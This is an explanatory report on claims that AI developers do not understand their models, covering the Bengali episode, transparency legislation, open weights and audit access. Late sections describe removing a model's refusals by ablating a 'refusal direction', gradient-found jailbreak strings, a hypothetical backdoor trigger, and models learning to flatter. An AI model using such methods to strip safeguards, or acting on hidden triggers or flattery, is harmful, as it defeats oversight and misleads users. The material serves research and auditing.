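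But in the same speech Pichai made a mistake of his own. "PaLM has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English," he said, meaning sentences in one language next to their translations in the other. In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, reported what was actually in PaLM's training data. Two of the three worked at Google. Their search had three main steps:

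1. A program labelled the language of each word, and picked out pieces of text that contained both English and another language.
2. A second program turned every sentence in those pieces into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and matched each sentence with the closest one in the other language.
3. The researchers kept only the close matches, and used further checks to remove likely mistakes, such as pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

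The researchers found more than 30 million translated pairs in 44 languages, such as the summary of a mathematics paper in English and then in French. They counted 43,046 pairs for Bengali. Some of these may be errors, because they checked a sample by hand only for French and expected their tools to be less accurate for languages with little text. Even if half were wrong, PaLM would have seen more than 20,000 examples of what Pichai said it had never seen.

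Briakou and colleagues also tested how much the prompt matters. They had PaLM translate English sentences into Bengali and scored how closely the results matched a human translation, letter by letter. With no examples and the languages labelled in English, PaLM wrote in Bengali only about two-thirds of the time and scored 27.8. With the labels in the local language, it nearly always wrote in Bengali and scored 43.5. Five sample translations raised the score to 47.2. The weights were the same each time, so this fits Mitchell's account well. It also explains how Google's staff could honestly feel they had discovered something after "very few amounts of prompting".

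It is harder to say whether PaLM could translate because it had seen translations. The researchers trained small versions of the model without the translated text, which made up only 0.5 percent of the training examples. For translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, removing it lowered the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 12.5 to 5.1 on a standard scale from 0 to 100. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters fell much less, from 24.0 to 22.2. Both models handled languages in Bengali's group poorly even when trained with the translations, so the experiment doesn't show how much PaLM's Bengali depended on those 43,046 texts.

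The episode mixed three kinds of ignorance. The voiceover was wrong because nobody at CBS read Google's paper, which showed that PaLM was trained on Bengali, or because somebody ignored it. When Pichai spoke, nobody had checked whether PaLM's training data included translations, and Google's researchers later found them by searching the company's files. Only the third kind came from the model's intrinsic opacity. Nobody could explain how PaLM's weights turned an English sentence into a Bengali one, and a list of its training texts wouldn't have explained it.

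Bender complained about the first two kinds. Bjarnason (2023) quotes her blog post in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, where she wrote that if you "create ignorance about the training data", the system's performance will of course be surprising. She also asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it, which Manyika hadn't explained. These are fair criticisms of the Bengali story, but they don't address what Pichai said about not knowing why a model gives a particular answer.

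Some corrections went too far in the other direction. The Daily Beast wrote that PaLM hadn't taught itself a new skill, and compared such programs to the word suggestions on a phone. PaLM didn't learn Bengali from a prompt, but Google hadn't set out to teach it to translate. The model had picked up the skill from text that nobody had selected for that purpose.

### How the wording changed

Pichai's "you" was vague, and news outlets interpreted it differently. Fortune (2023) reported that his engineers didn't fully understand parts of the technology. The Blaze's headline, *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how his AI works*, applied the remark to Pichai himself. The article's web address has stronger wording, "doesn't know how his own AI works", perhaps left over from an earlier headline.

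The shorter wording suggests that Pichai doesn't know how his own product works, though his engineers might. He had said that no one in the field, including his engineers, fully understood it. Dropping "fully" also turns partial understanding into none.

Other outlets extended the claim to more models. Fox News' *Google CEO admits people ‘don’t fully understand’ how artificial intelligence works* says Pichai warned that neither he nor other experts fully understood models like ChatGPT. He hadn't mentioned ChatGPT, which belongs to OpenAI, in that answer. The inference was reasonable, since he had said the whole field had the problem, but the article presents it as his warning. It also misquotes him as saying "You don't fully tell why it said this".

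Two outlets attributed Pelley's claim about Bard and Bengali to Pichai. Joshua Young of the Post Millennial wrote that Pichai had said Bard learned to translate Bengali without a programmer teaching it the language. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* reported Mitchell's correction that the claim was false, but quoted Pelley's voiceover as Pichai's words.

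Quartz kept Pichai's remark about having "some ideas", but it also repeated as fact that the system hadn't been trained to know Bengali. By 21 April the story had reached Dhaka, where Asia News Network's *Google’s AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023) reported that many of Google's experts were "baffled and perplexed". Pelley had said only that the process was not well understood. The article noted directly under its headline that experts on Twitter had called the story untrue.

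Reporters had already changed the letter in similar ways. The institute had written about "digital minds" that no one can understand. The Verge, among others, replaced "digital minds" with "machine learning systems" and quoted the rest of the sentence. The new wording avoids suggesting that the programs have minds, but it makes the claim too broad, because machine learning also includes spam filters and formulas with two inputs, some of which a person can work through by hand.

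One trade site presented the sentence as a fear about what AI might become once it could improve itself. But the institute had written that nobody could understand the systems companies were already building in March 2023. A reader of the trade site would have thought that people understood the existing models and that only some future system would be a mystery.

The reports changed the original claims in different ways. The Blaze and the Dhaka report made people sound more ignorant than they had said they were, while the trade site described the ignorance as future rather than present. In each case, a reader needs the transcript or the letter to learn the original claim.

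### Advertising and blame

Mitchell wrote that keeping up a belief in "magic" properties served Google's PR goals. Bender suspected that Google was either overstating what its system could do or trying to avoid accountability for it. If they are right, developers' statements that they don't understand their own systems are poor evidence that they really don't.

The suspicion that these claims were marketing is much stronger for the Bengali story than for the black box remark. A program that teaches itself languages sounds impressive, and Google was trying to catch up with Microsoft. "We can't tell why it gets things wrong" is a less obvious sales pitch, and Pichai made that remark in an interview in which he also admitted that Bard made things up and that no one had solved the problem. But candour can also be good publicity, and Fordyce and Murray read the interview as an attempt to take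 the high road by being open about the technology's flaws.

Developers had said much the same before the rush to sell chatbots. In March 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fortune (2021) quoted Sutskever saying that "we don't understand how these neural networks work" and that this made it hard to reason about their errors. He worried that testing might miss hidden weaknesses. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, so he had a commercial interest, but telling customers that a product may have hidden weaknesses would be an unusual way to advertise it.

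Academic researchers describe the same problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares building a language model to gardening. He says you can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it, and still not know how the tomato plant works. A company could exaggerate its ignorance of its own model, but it couldn't stop outside researchers from explaining a published model such as Pythia.

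The worry about blame is different because it would matter even if the ignorance were genuine. Bender told BuzzFeed News that when technology leaders talk about mysterious "emergent" properties, they make it harder to write suitable regulation. She wanted the public to hold companies accountable and not let them shift that accountability onto their systems. Pelley's voiceover made that shift easy, since a program that adapts "on its own" sounds as though it acts without its makers.

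But not understanding something is a weak excuse for whoever chose to release it. In English and American law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a visitor, even if they know little about tigers. A drug company can be liable for a harmful drug without knowing how it works. In both cases liability depends on what people chose to keep or sell, and Google chose to release Bard. Pelley was making this point when he asked why Google had released something it didn't fully understand. In his view, ignorance is a reason to be more careful, and a company that admits to it has a greater duty to test.

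The law of negligence usually asks whether a harm was foreseeable. Developers have said publicly that they expect the common failures, and Pichai called hallucinations "expected". A company that knows some answers will be false, but not which ones, is in much the same position as a factory that knows one bolt in a thousand will break. It would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that nobody can foresee what a black box will do, though that argument may sometimes work for a truly strange failure.

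The excuse is even weaker for facts a company could have looked up. Finding the Bengali in PaLM's training data didn't require a theory of neural networks. Mitchell (2024) told the same Senate subcommittee a year and a half later, in *Oversight of AI*, that the gaps in the industry's approach included foresight, due diligence, and the rigorous measurement of data, models and systems. Companies can do all of these without explaining a single neuron, so lawmakers could require them now.

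Critics of the broadcast could accept everything Pichai said about the black box and still hold Google responsible for Bard, because they disagreed with him about what that implied.

### Leaders' statements since then

By April 2025 Amodei was making a broader claim than he had in 2023. He wrote in his essay on interpretability, "We do not understand how our own AI creations work." Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had written nearly the same thing two years earlier.

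OpenAI's wording had become milder by November 2025. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, the company wrote that networks "remain difficult to understand" and that their connections form a dense web "that no human can easily decipher". It attributed the difficulty to how developers train these networks, which few of the 2023 statements did. The company was trying to get around this by training models whose steps are simpler and easier to trace.

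In 2026, researchers such as Cammarata and Nanda argued publicly about how much of a network people could already understand. Neither runs a company, but both know more about how these models work inside than most people who do, and neither claimed that developers could now explain a whole model.

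## Where the claim was read as a complaint about secrecy

Emily Bender answered the Future of Life Institute's letter almost sentence by sentence in a thread on social media. She responded to the word "control" by saying that companies could decline to release their chatbots. On "understand", she conceded that there were "plenty of open questions" about how deep neural networks map inputs to outputs, but wrote that researchers would be much better placed to study them if the labs disclosed their training data, architectures and training methods.

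The institute had complained that nobody could explain these networks. Bender conceded this in calmer words, as "open questions", before she asked for records, and further down the thread she agreed that "transparent" and "interpretable" were both sensible aims for AI systems. The records wouldn't explain the networks, but she was redirecting the claim from something nobody knew to something particular companies knew and could publish whenever they liked.

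### The argument for disclosure

Spelled out, Bender's reply has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Outside researchers lack basic information about models such as GPT-4.
2. That information would help them study the models.
3. Disclosure is therefore the first remedy.

She didn't state the conclusion in those words, but her reply points towards it.

The first premise was true in March 2023 and stayed true. A year later, Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) named GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini among the commercial models whose makers had not disclosed their training datasets. Outsiders had to study substitutes. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* mentions that the *Washington Post* analysed C4, a public collection of web text, because it couldn't get the text ChatGPT was trained on. The newspaper's findings about C4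 may not hold for ChatGPT.

But the labs may lack some of this information too, as Bender herself had argued. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) warned that the difficulty of "understanding what is in the training data" grows with the size of models. (A stochastic parrot is their name for a program that strings words together by probability, without regard to meaning.) MIT Technology Review (2020), which reported on the paper before its publication, quoted its criticism of "datasets too large to document". Even if a lab published such a dataset, somebody would still have to find out what is in it.

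The second premise holds better for some questions than for others. Gary Marcus gave the best example in its favour in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said the biggest scientific challenge in understanding these models was how they generalise, meaning what they memorise and what new things they can do (official hearing record, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). The more a test overlaps with the training data, the less its result shows about how a model generalises.

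Suppose GPT-4 answers 80 out of 100 exam questions correctly. A researcher searches its training text and finds 60 of the questions there, with their answers. The model got 57 of those right but only 23 of the other 40, so its score on new questions was about 58 percent. OpenAI had run this kind of check by 2023, but outsiders had to trust its reported results. The search wouldn't show how the model answered the 23 new questions, or whether it had remembered the other 57 answers or worked some of them out.

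The data would have helped less with another example from the same hearing. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing an imitation of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. He had asked ChatGPT why it chose the statement's themes, and it replied that he had a strong record on consumer protection and civil rights. OpenAI's training data could have shown whether ChatGPT had read about his record, but not whether it chose the themes for that reason or made up the reason afterwards.

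Disclosing the architecture would answer other questions, such as how large GPT-4 was and which published models resembled it. Outsiders could then better judge whether findings about one model were likely to apply to another. Disclosure would also have helped with the institute's proposed pause. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* repeats Margaret Mitchell's remark to Reuters that it was unclear which systems would count as "more powerful than GPT-4". Because GPT-4's size and computation were secret, an outside auditor would have had little to compare other systems with.

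Records of the training method could explain some changes in behaviour. If a new version of a chatbot refused more medical questions than the last one, the records might show that the people who ranked its answers had preferred refusals. But the records would not show what had changed in the weights, or why the chatbot refused one harmless question and answered a similar one.

Bender's list of things to disclose also leaves out the weights, which researchers need most if they want to explain how a network maps inputs to outputs. Without the weights, they can't switch off a neuron to see what changes. In principle, a rich laboratory could use the data, the architecture and the training method to train its own GPT-4. But if it started from different random weights, it would end up with different final weights, and its findings about the copy might not apply to the original.

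So the second premise is true of many questions about a model. It is weakest for the "open questions" that Bender had just granted, though it has some truth even there. McCoy and colleagues used the kind of training GPT-4 had received to predict its mistakes with ciphers. Google's researchers removed the translations from the training data of smaller models and learned something about how PaLM came to translate. Both explanations are partial, but they started from facts about training.

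Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "first" means. If it refers to timing, Bender had a strong case, because the labs already had most of the records and governments could demand them without waiting for a scientific discovery. But publishing the records doesn't guarantee that anyone benefits. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites an argument by Guha and colleagues that disclosure rules may be feasible and cheap to adopt but still not give consumers protection they can act on.

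If "first" means most important, the answer depends on what one is afraid of. Bender was worried about the concentration of power, damage to the supply of information, and the environment, and she wrote in her thread that the risks had never been about AI that was "too powerful". Data and training records are useful evidence about all three of her concerns. They help much less with the institute's fear that a network would do something its developers had neither foreseen nor intended.

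Cynthia Rudin, who had studied COMPAS, proposed a different remedy, which was to build interpretable models from the start. In a statement to the Senate, she used "black box" for a model whose workings people can't follow, and warned that the usual tools for explaining such models often give explanations that don't match what the model does. She considers interpretable models just as accurate for data in tables and for many problems with images. They do address intrinsic opacity, but in 2023 nobody could build an interpretable substitute for GPT-4.

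### The *Stochastic Parrots* statement

The institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* in the letter's first footnote. The paper's four authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a joint reply published on 31 March 2023 through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). Gebru and Mitchell had both worked on AI ethics at Google.

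They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognize synthetic media. But they accused the institute of ignoring harms that were already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", which they thought deceives people into believing a sentient being is behind the text, and so shifts responsibility from the builders to the product.

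*Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023) quotes the ethicists' demand for "regulation that enforces transparency", which would require companies to "document and disclose the training data and model architectures". The ethicists also argued that people should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and that companies should answer for what their products produce.

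"Document" and "disclose" are different duties. To document a dataset, a company has to find out what is in it and write that down, which deals with unexamined facts. Disclosing it means telling other people, which deals with secrecy. Neither duty would require anyone to explain how the weights produce an answer, but this isn't a flaw in the statement, which contains no discussion of whether the creators understood their models.

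Their demands predated the letter. A reading list from the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure includes earlier proposals by three of the four: Bender's data statements for collections of language, Gebru's datasheets for datasets, and Mitchell's model cards. A datasheet records where a dataset came from, how people collected it and what it is suitable for. A model card gives similar information about a finished model, along with its test results. All of these proposals came at least a year before GPT-4.

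The statement also makes more sense given that its authors wanted to protect and give a say to artists whose work companies had used without permission, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. An artist who suspects that a company trained a model on her paintings needs to know what was in the dataset. She can find that out, and perhaps sue, without anyone explaining how the model's neurons work.

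Mitchell's 2024 Senate testimony supports this reading. She listed several gaps in how the industry develops AI. The first was the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs, and the fourth was transparency. She is unlikely to have listed them separately if she thought they were the same problem.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote by telling Reuters that citing people only means claiming their support for one sentence. Even that support was doubtful here, because the sentence was about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and Bender had already objected in her thread that the paper was about language models, not AI of that kind.

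### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act

Other people offered disclosure as an answer to opacity. This report documents too few cases to show how common the confusion was. The clearest is a statement by Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, who introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act with Anna Eshoo of California on 22 December 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

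The Falls Church News-Press (2023), a local paper in Virginia, printed the sponsors' announcement. In it, Beyer noted people often call foundation models black boxes, and complained that it was "hard to explain why a model gives a particular response". He said that telling users how a company had built a model, and "what background information it bases its results on", would greatly increase transparency.

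Beyer complains that the models are intrinsically opaque, but his remedy addresses secrecy. Strictly speaking, he promised only more transparency, not an explanation of any response, but most readers would take his second sentence as the answer to his first. The words "background information" add to the confusion by suggesting that a model looks up its training texts when it answers. In fact, those texts shaped the weights during training, and the model doesn't need them afterwards.

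Beyer cited rejected housing and loan applications as examples of why this matters. If a bank's model turns down an applicant, a description of its training data might reveal that the data included very few applicants like her. That would be a good reason to distrust the decision, but it wouldn't explain why the model made it.

The bill itself is more sensible than the statement. The U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, to write disclosure rules for models with at least a billion parameters. The rules would have covered services that produced over 100,000 outputs or had over 30,000 users a month. The Commission was to consider requiring companies to report:

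- where the training data came from, what they consisted of, and how the company had filtered and labelled them
- what the model was for, and its known limits and risks
- how it did in tests, including on questions about medicine, elections and policing
- how much computing power it took to train and run

The bill's stated aims are to help copyright owners enforce their rights and to help users make informed choices, and its list suits both. The list doesn't include the weights or an explanation of an answer, and the words "black box" don't appear in the bill.

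One of the bill's findings contains a different confusion. It attributes inaccurate or biased outputs to limited training data, limited training methods or "a lack of disclosures" about them. Poor data can make a model wrong, but publishing the data wouldn't change the model's answers. It might help users avoid relying on the model where its data were thin, which may be what the sponsors had in mind.

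Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning when he introduced the bill, so he may well have known the difference and chosen a familiar phrase. Others then repeated the connection, including the website Tech Policy Press. Its summary, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), described the bill as increasing transparency around "black boxes" by having companies disclose training data and documentation. It left out Beyer's remark about explaining a particular response, which was the only clue that "black box" might mean something disclosure couldn't fix.

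The bill did not become law, and Beyer introduced a new version in March 2026 with Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) repeats Beyer's 2023 statement, except that black-box models now "do not inherently give consumers the tools to understand" a particular response. In 2023 he had said the response was hard to explain, without saying for whom. The new wording limits the difficulty to consumers, and readers could easily infer that developers have the tools. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, went further, explaining "black box" to mean that users aren't "privy" to why a model answers as it does. People are usually privy to secrets, so this wording suggests that somebody knows the reason.

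In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Beyer said he didn't want companies to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math". He wanted only some insight into how they train and test their models, which is a fair description of the bill. But "their algorithm" is ambiguous in the way Creel described, since it could mean the procedure that trains a network or the one the trained network carries out. OpenAI can keep its training procedure secret, but it has no written copy of the procedure the trained network carries out to give away.

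The same article quotes a critic, Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, who thought the bill was less about transparency than about creating new ways to sue AI companies. The bill's supporters include SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. Copyright lawsuits are one use for which a good description of the training data might be enough, so Levine's criticism is also a reason to think the bill would achieve something.

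### The Senate hearing of May 2023

At the hearing that Blumenthal opened with his cloned voice, the speakers used "transparency" to mean different things. Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted consumers to know when they were dealing with an AI system, and companies to say what they had trained it on. MediaWell, a site that follows research on media and politics, carried a comment that transparency was the one regulatory idea that seemed to appeal to everyone. Its broad appeal probably came partly from people meaning different things by it.

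Blumenthal also proposed labels for AI like those on food. He asked Altman whether independent laboratories should tell people if they could trust a model's content, "what the ingredients are", and what garbage might be going in. Altman thought it was a great idea. The comparison overstates what disclosure can do. A list of ingredients is useful to someone with a nut allergy because doctors know what nuts do to that person. Nobody could have told from a list of GPT-4's training texts whether the model would be right about a dangerous combination of drugs, which was one of Blumenthal's worries. Finding that out requires testing the model, which Blumenthal also wanted.

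Marcus mostly distinguished secrecy from a lack of understanding. In his opening statement he said that current systems were not transparent, and added separately that "even their makers don't entirely understand how they work". Later he said of GPT-4's training data, "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." Altman could have said on the spot what was in the data, at least if OpenAI had examined it closely enough, but he too lacked a full understanding of how the systems worked.

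He was less careful in another answer. Tech Policy Press quotes him saying that "we need transparency about the data" and, immediately afterwards, that "we need to know more about how the models work". OpenAI could have met the first demand by publishing its records, but it couldn't fully have met the second, for the reason Marcus gave in his opening statement.

In written answers to the senators a month later, *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) used "black box" in yet another sense, for systems that can't identify the sources of a picture or text they produce and pay the artists. He suggested a deadline of perhaps three years, after which such systems would lose legal access to copyrighted material. He also wanted government inspectors to be able to ask whether a given artwork was in a system's training set. Inspectors could check this by searching a company's files. Tracing a finished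 picture back to the works that shaped it is much harder, because thousands of them may each have changed the weights slightly. Marcus seems to have recognised this, since he proposed giving companies time to develop better systems and didn't just ask them to open their files.

An article on Big Think discusses "data transparency" and "algorithmic transparency" separately. Under the second, it argues that people who are refused loans should be able to ask why, and then says that nobody knows exactly why a generative model produces what it does. The article distinguishes the two problems, but because it uses "transparency" for both, a reader who saw only the headings might think companies were withholding the algorithm's reasons along with the data.

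### Why the confusion came easily

About a week before the date on the letter, OpenAI had declined to say how it built GPT-4, which many readers considered the biggest news of the month. When the institute then wrote that no one could understand such systems, it was natural for readers to connect the two and easy to overlook the phrase "not even their creators".

The double meanings of "black box" and "transparent" made it even easier to read the claim as a complaint about secrecy. "Understand" also has two meanings. When Bender and her co-authors wrote about "understanding what is in the training data", they meant knowing what a dataset contains, which requires searching the files. The institute used the same verb for knowledge that searching the files would not provide.

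Secrecy and a lack of understanding look alike to anyone outside a lab. A person who got a strange answer from ChatGPT in 2023 didn't know why, and couldn't tell whether an engineer at OpenAI did. To find out, they would have had to see the company's files, which were closed to them.

Lawmakers had a practical reason to read the claim as a complaint about secrecy. Congress can order a company to publish a list of its datasets, and fine it if it refuses. It can't usefully order the company to explain a network that nobody can explain. It could forbid companies to sell models they can't explain, but in 2023 that would have banned every large language model on the market. So a legislator who worries about black boxes and wants a law that companies can obey is likely to ask for records.

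## What publishing a model reveals and what it does not

In late 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told two governments that the black box was no longer a problem. The firm had invested in AI start-ups and was lobbying against restrictions on open-source models. It made the claim in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, and in a letter to President Biden that it posted on 3 November, four days after he signed an executive order on AI.

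Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders, signed the letter to Biden. So did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and John Carmack, a programmer best known for the game *Doom*, who had since founded an AI company. In *Open Source AI*, McNamara (2023) also names Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, among the senders.

### "Resolved this issue"

Both documents contain the same sentence, in which the firm noted that advocates of AI safety rules often describe models as black boxes, "where the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent". The firm answered that recent progress in AI had "resolved this issue", and that this secured the integrity of what it called "open-source code models".

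The firm was writing about a model's logic, not about files that companies withhold, so it was claiming that researchers had overcome intrinsic opacity. It didn't say in that sentence which advances it meant. The best candidate was Anthropic's October 2023 study, which had found readable features in one 512-neuron layer of a small model. Nobody had explained how that model or the much larger Llama 2 produced a sentence.

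The second half of the sentence wouldn't follow from the first even if the first were true. Someone who fully understood Llama 2 still couldn't stop a stranger from downloading it, retraining it to give bad medical advice and passing on the altered copy. And people can easily check that a copy is genuine, whether or not anyone understands the model, by comparing a short fingerprint calculated from the file with the one the publisher gives.

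The phrase "open-source code" may have made the claim sound more plausible than it was. Programmers have long argued that publishing software makes it safer, because anyone can read the code and find mistakes. But a language model's code mostly describes how to multiply and add. The file that defines GPT-2 has fewer than 200 lines, and a competent programmer could check it in an afternoon without learning why the model prefers one word to another. Those preferences depend on the weights, which nobody can read the way programmers read code.

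Carmack later said he hadn't proofread the letter, and both he and Casado admitted the claim was false. The journalist Garrison Lovely publicised their replies on X in June 2024. LeCun had shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, so he was well placed to notice the mistake before he signed.

Some safety researchers thought Anthropic was partly to blame. Stephen Casper, who studies how to audit AI systems, wrote in May 2024 that Anthropic oversold its interpretability research, which seemed to have contributed to the firm's claim. Others replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done. Chris Olah had just told the *New York Times* that there were "lots of other challenges ahead", though he added that the scariest one "no longer seems like a roadblock". Casper accepted that Olah's team was careful about such limits, but still thought people in government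 must have got the misconception from somewhere.

Casper was responding to a new study in which Anthropic had found features in one of its commercial models. The firm wrote its letters months before that study, so only Anthropic's earlier publicity could have misled it. In October 2023 Anthropic said that the next main obstacle was engineering, which a hopeful investor might have taken to mean that success was near. But Anthropic was still describing an unsolved problem, and nobody has shown that whoever drafted the letters had read its work, so the firm is responsible for the mistake.

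### What the Lords recommended

Andreessen Horowitz had better arguments for open models. In *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm pointed out that university researchers can't afford to train a large model themselves, so they could hardly take part in the research without published ones. This is true. Outsiders need the weights because so much remains to be explained, which is nearly the opposite of saying that the research is finished.

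The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for evidence from July to September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. At one public session, it questioned Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, whose organisations support open models, as well as a professor of safety-critical systems and the co-head of a company that audits AI. Unlike Andreessen Horowitz, which had treated openness as a single thing, Solaiman had argued in a paper that year that there are degrees of openness, since a developer can publish a model's weights but not its data, or let people query it but not download it.

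The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) asked the government to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy without favouring open models over closed ones, and it sided neither with the firm nor against it. It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models and a way for copyright owners to check what companies had trained on. Neither of these recommendations depended on whether anyone understood how the models worked, because a test can reveal that a model gives dangerous instructions even if nobody knows why, and a copyright owner only needs to search the data. Mandatory tests would still have been harder to justify if the firm had been right that the models' inner workings were understood.

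### OpenAI publishes its weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It published their size and architecture, which it had refused to do for GPT-4. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters in 36 layers. Each layer has 128 experts and uses four of them for each word, so only about 5 billion parameters are active at a time. The smaller model runs on a good laptop. OpenAI kept the training data secret, saying only that it was mostly English text with an emphasis on science, mathematics and programming.

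Anyone who downloads gpt-oss can record every activation while it writes. OpenAI's engineers could already do this with GPT-4, but outsiders could not. Anyone with the download can also change the activations and see what happens. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues did both with 13 earlier open-weight models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). To study what happens inside a chatbot when it refuses a harmful request, they averaged its activations over many harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other.

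The calculation is easy to follow with two activations in place of the thousands a real model has at each layer. Suppose they average 5 and 6 on harmful requests, and 2 and 2 on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, which is 5, gives a "refusal direction" of (0.6, 0.8). Now somebody makes a new harmful request, and the activations are 4 and 7. They contain this much of the refusal direction:

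4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8

Subtracting 8 × (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 7) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component in the direction (0.6, 0.8), since −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

When the researchers did this throughout a real model, it mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and answered them. When they added the direction during harmless requests, the model refused those. They could also make the first change permanent by editing the weights, without further training. This counts against Andreessen Horowitz's remark about integrity, because a little understanding of an open model made its safety training easier to remove.

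The result is a discovery about the inside of these models that nobody could have made by typing questions into a chatbot. But it explains only one step in the process. It doesn't show how the earlier layers recognise a request as harmful, or why a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer program. Answering those questions requires new research on the same weights.

Outsiders can also retrain an open-weight model. OpenAI expected this, and before releasing gpt-oss-120b, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could at biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, one of the company's closed models. Shortly after the release, the researcher Jack Morris retrained the smaller gpt-oss model on ordinary web text so that it would continue whatever text it was given instead of behaving like an assistant. When he gave it the openings of passages from six books,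 it reproduced passages from three of the books word for word.

Morris had recovered a little of what OpenAI was keeping secret, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce a passage that wasn't in its training data. He couldn't get a list of the training data this way. The three passages the model failed to reproduce may also have been in the training data, since models don't memorise everything they are trained on.

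So gpt-oss is roughly the reverse of COMPAS, whose formula is secret but simple. Only OpenAI's engineers still have access to the training data, but even they have no file that explains how the weights produce a sentence. Neither they nor outsiders can assume that findings about gpt-oss are true of the models behind ChatGPT.

### Three kinds of access for auditors

A company can show an auditor a model's weights without publishing them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient*, which Casper and colleagues published in January 2024, compares what auditors can do when they can only query a model, when they can also access its weights and activations, and when they can read documents about how the company built and tested it.

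Suppose a contractor has secretly added training examples that teach a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains three particular unrelated words. The model behaves as intended on all other requests.

An auditor who can only send queries has almost no chance of finding this. If there are 50,000 words to choose from, there are

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 125 trillion

ways to pick three in order. At a million queries per second, trying them all would take about four years. The auditor could run a sensible set of tests, pass the model and be wrong.

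With the weights, the auditor can search by working backwards from an unwanted answer to the words of the request, much as developers work backwards from an answer to the weights in training. One pass estimates how replacing each word would affect the answer, whereas someone limited to queries would have to try the replacements one at a time. Zou, Wang and colleagues used this method in 2023 to find strings of near-gibberish that made open models answer harmful questions, and many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT. The method may still miss the contractor's trigger. If two of the three words have no effect without the third, the estimates won't show the auditor which words to try. The auditor could look for suspicious activations instead, but nobody has a complete list of what a large model's activations mean.

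An auditor with access to the company's documents, including the training data, might find the trigger in an afternoon. The auditor would search the data for insecure code, notice that the same three words repeatedly appear next to it, and try those words on the model. The company could have found the trigger too, but nobody had checked the data for it.

Documents are much less useful for finding out about a bad habit that nobody planted. A model might learn to flatter its users from thousands of ordinary conversations in which people gave higher marks to flattering answers. An auditor could read all of them and still not know how strong the habit is, or when it outweighs the model's tendency to tell the truth. Finding that out requires testing the model, and explaining the habit requires studying the model's weights. Each kind of access makes up for some weaknesses in the others, which is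 why Casper and colleagues want auditors to have all of them.

Supporters of open models have cited the paper. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process March 25 2024* (2024), sent to a US government agency studying open weights, quotes the paper's finding that auditors with access to a model's internals can "perform stronger attacks, more thoroughly interpret models, and conduct fine-tuning". This finding supports publishing weights, but Casper and colleagues also describe ways of giving auditors this access without publishing anything, for example by having them work on the company's premises or through a connection that lets them run experiments without copying the model. Access for auditors is easier to justify than access for everyone, because an auditor can sign a contract.

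### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders check its work more than once, and the results suggest what such access can and can't achieve. In August 2026 it published its *Risk Report*, a long assessment of the danger from its own models. Much of the report deals with misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company argued, among other things, that its models were very unlikely to have a severe and widespread misalignment that it didn't know about.

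Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to cut or block what they wrote, but removed nothing.

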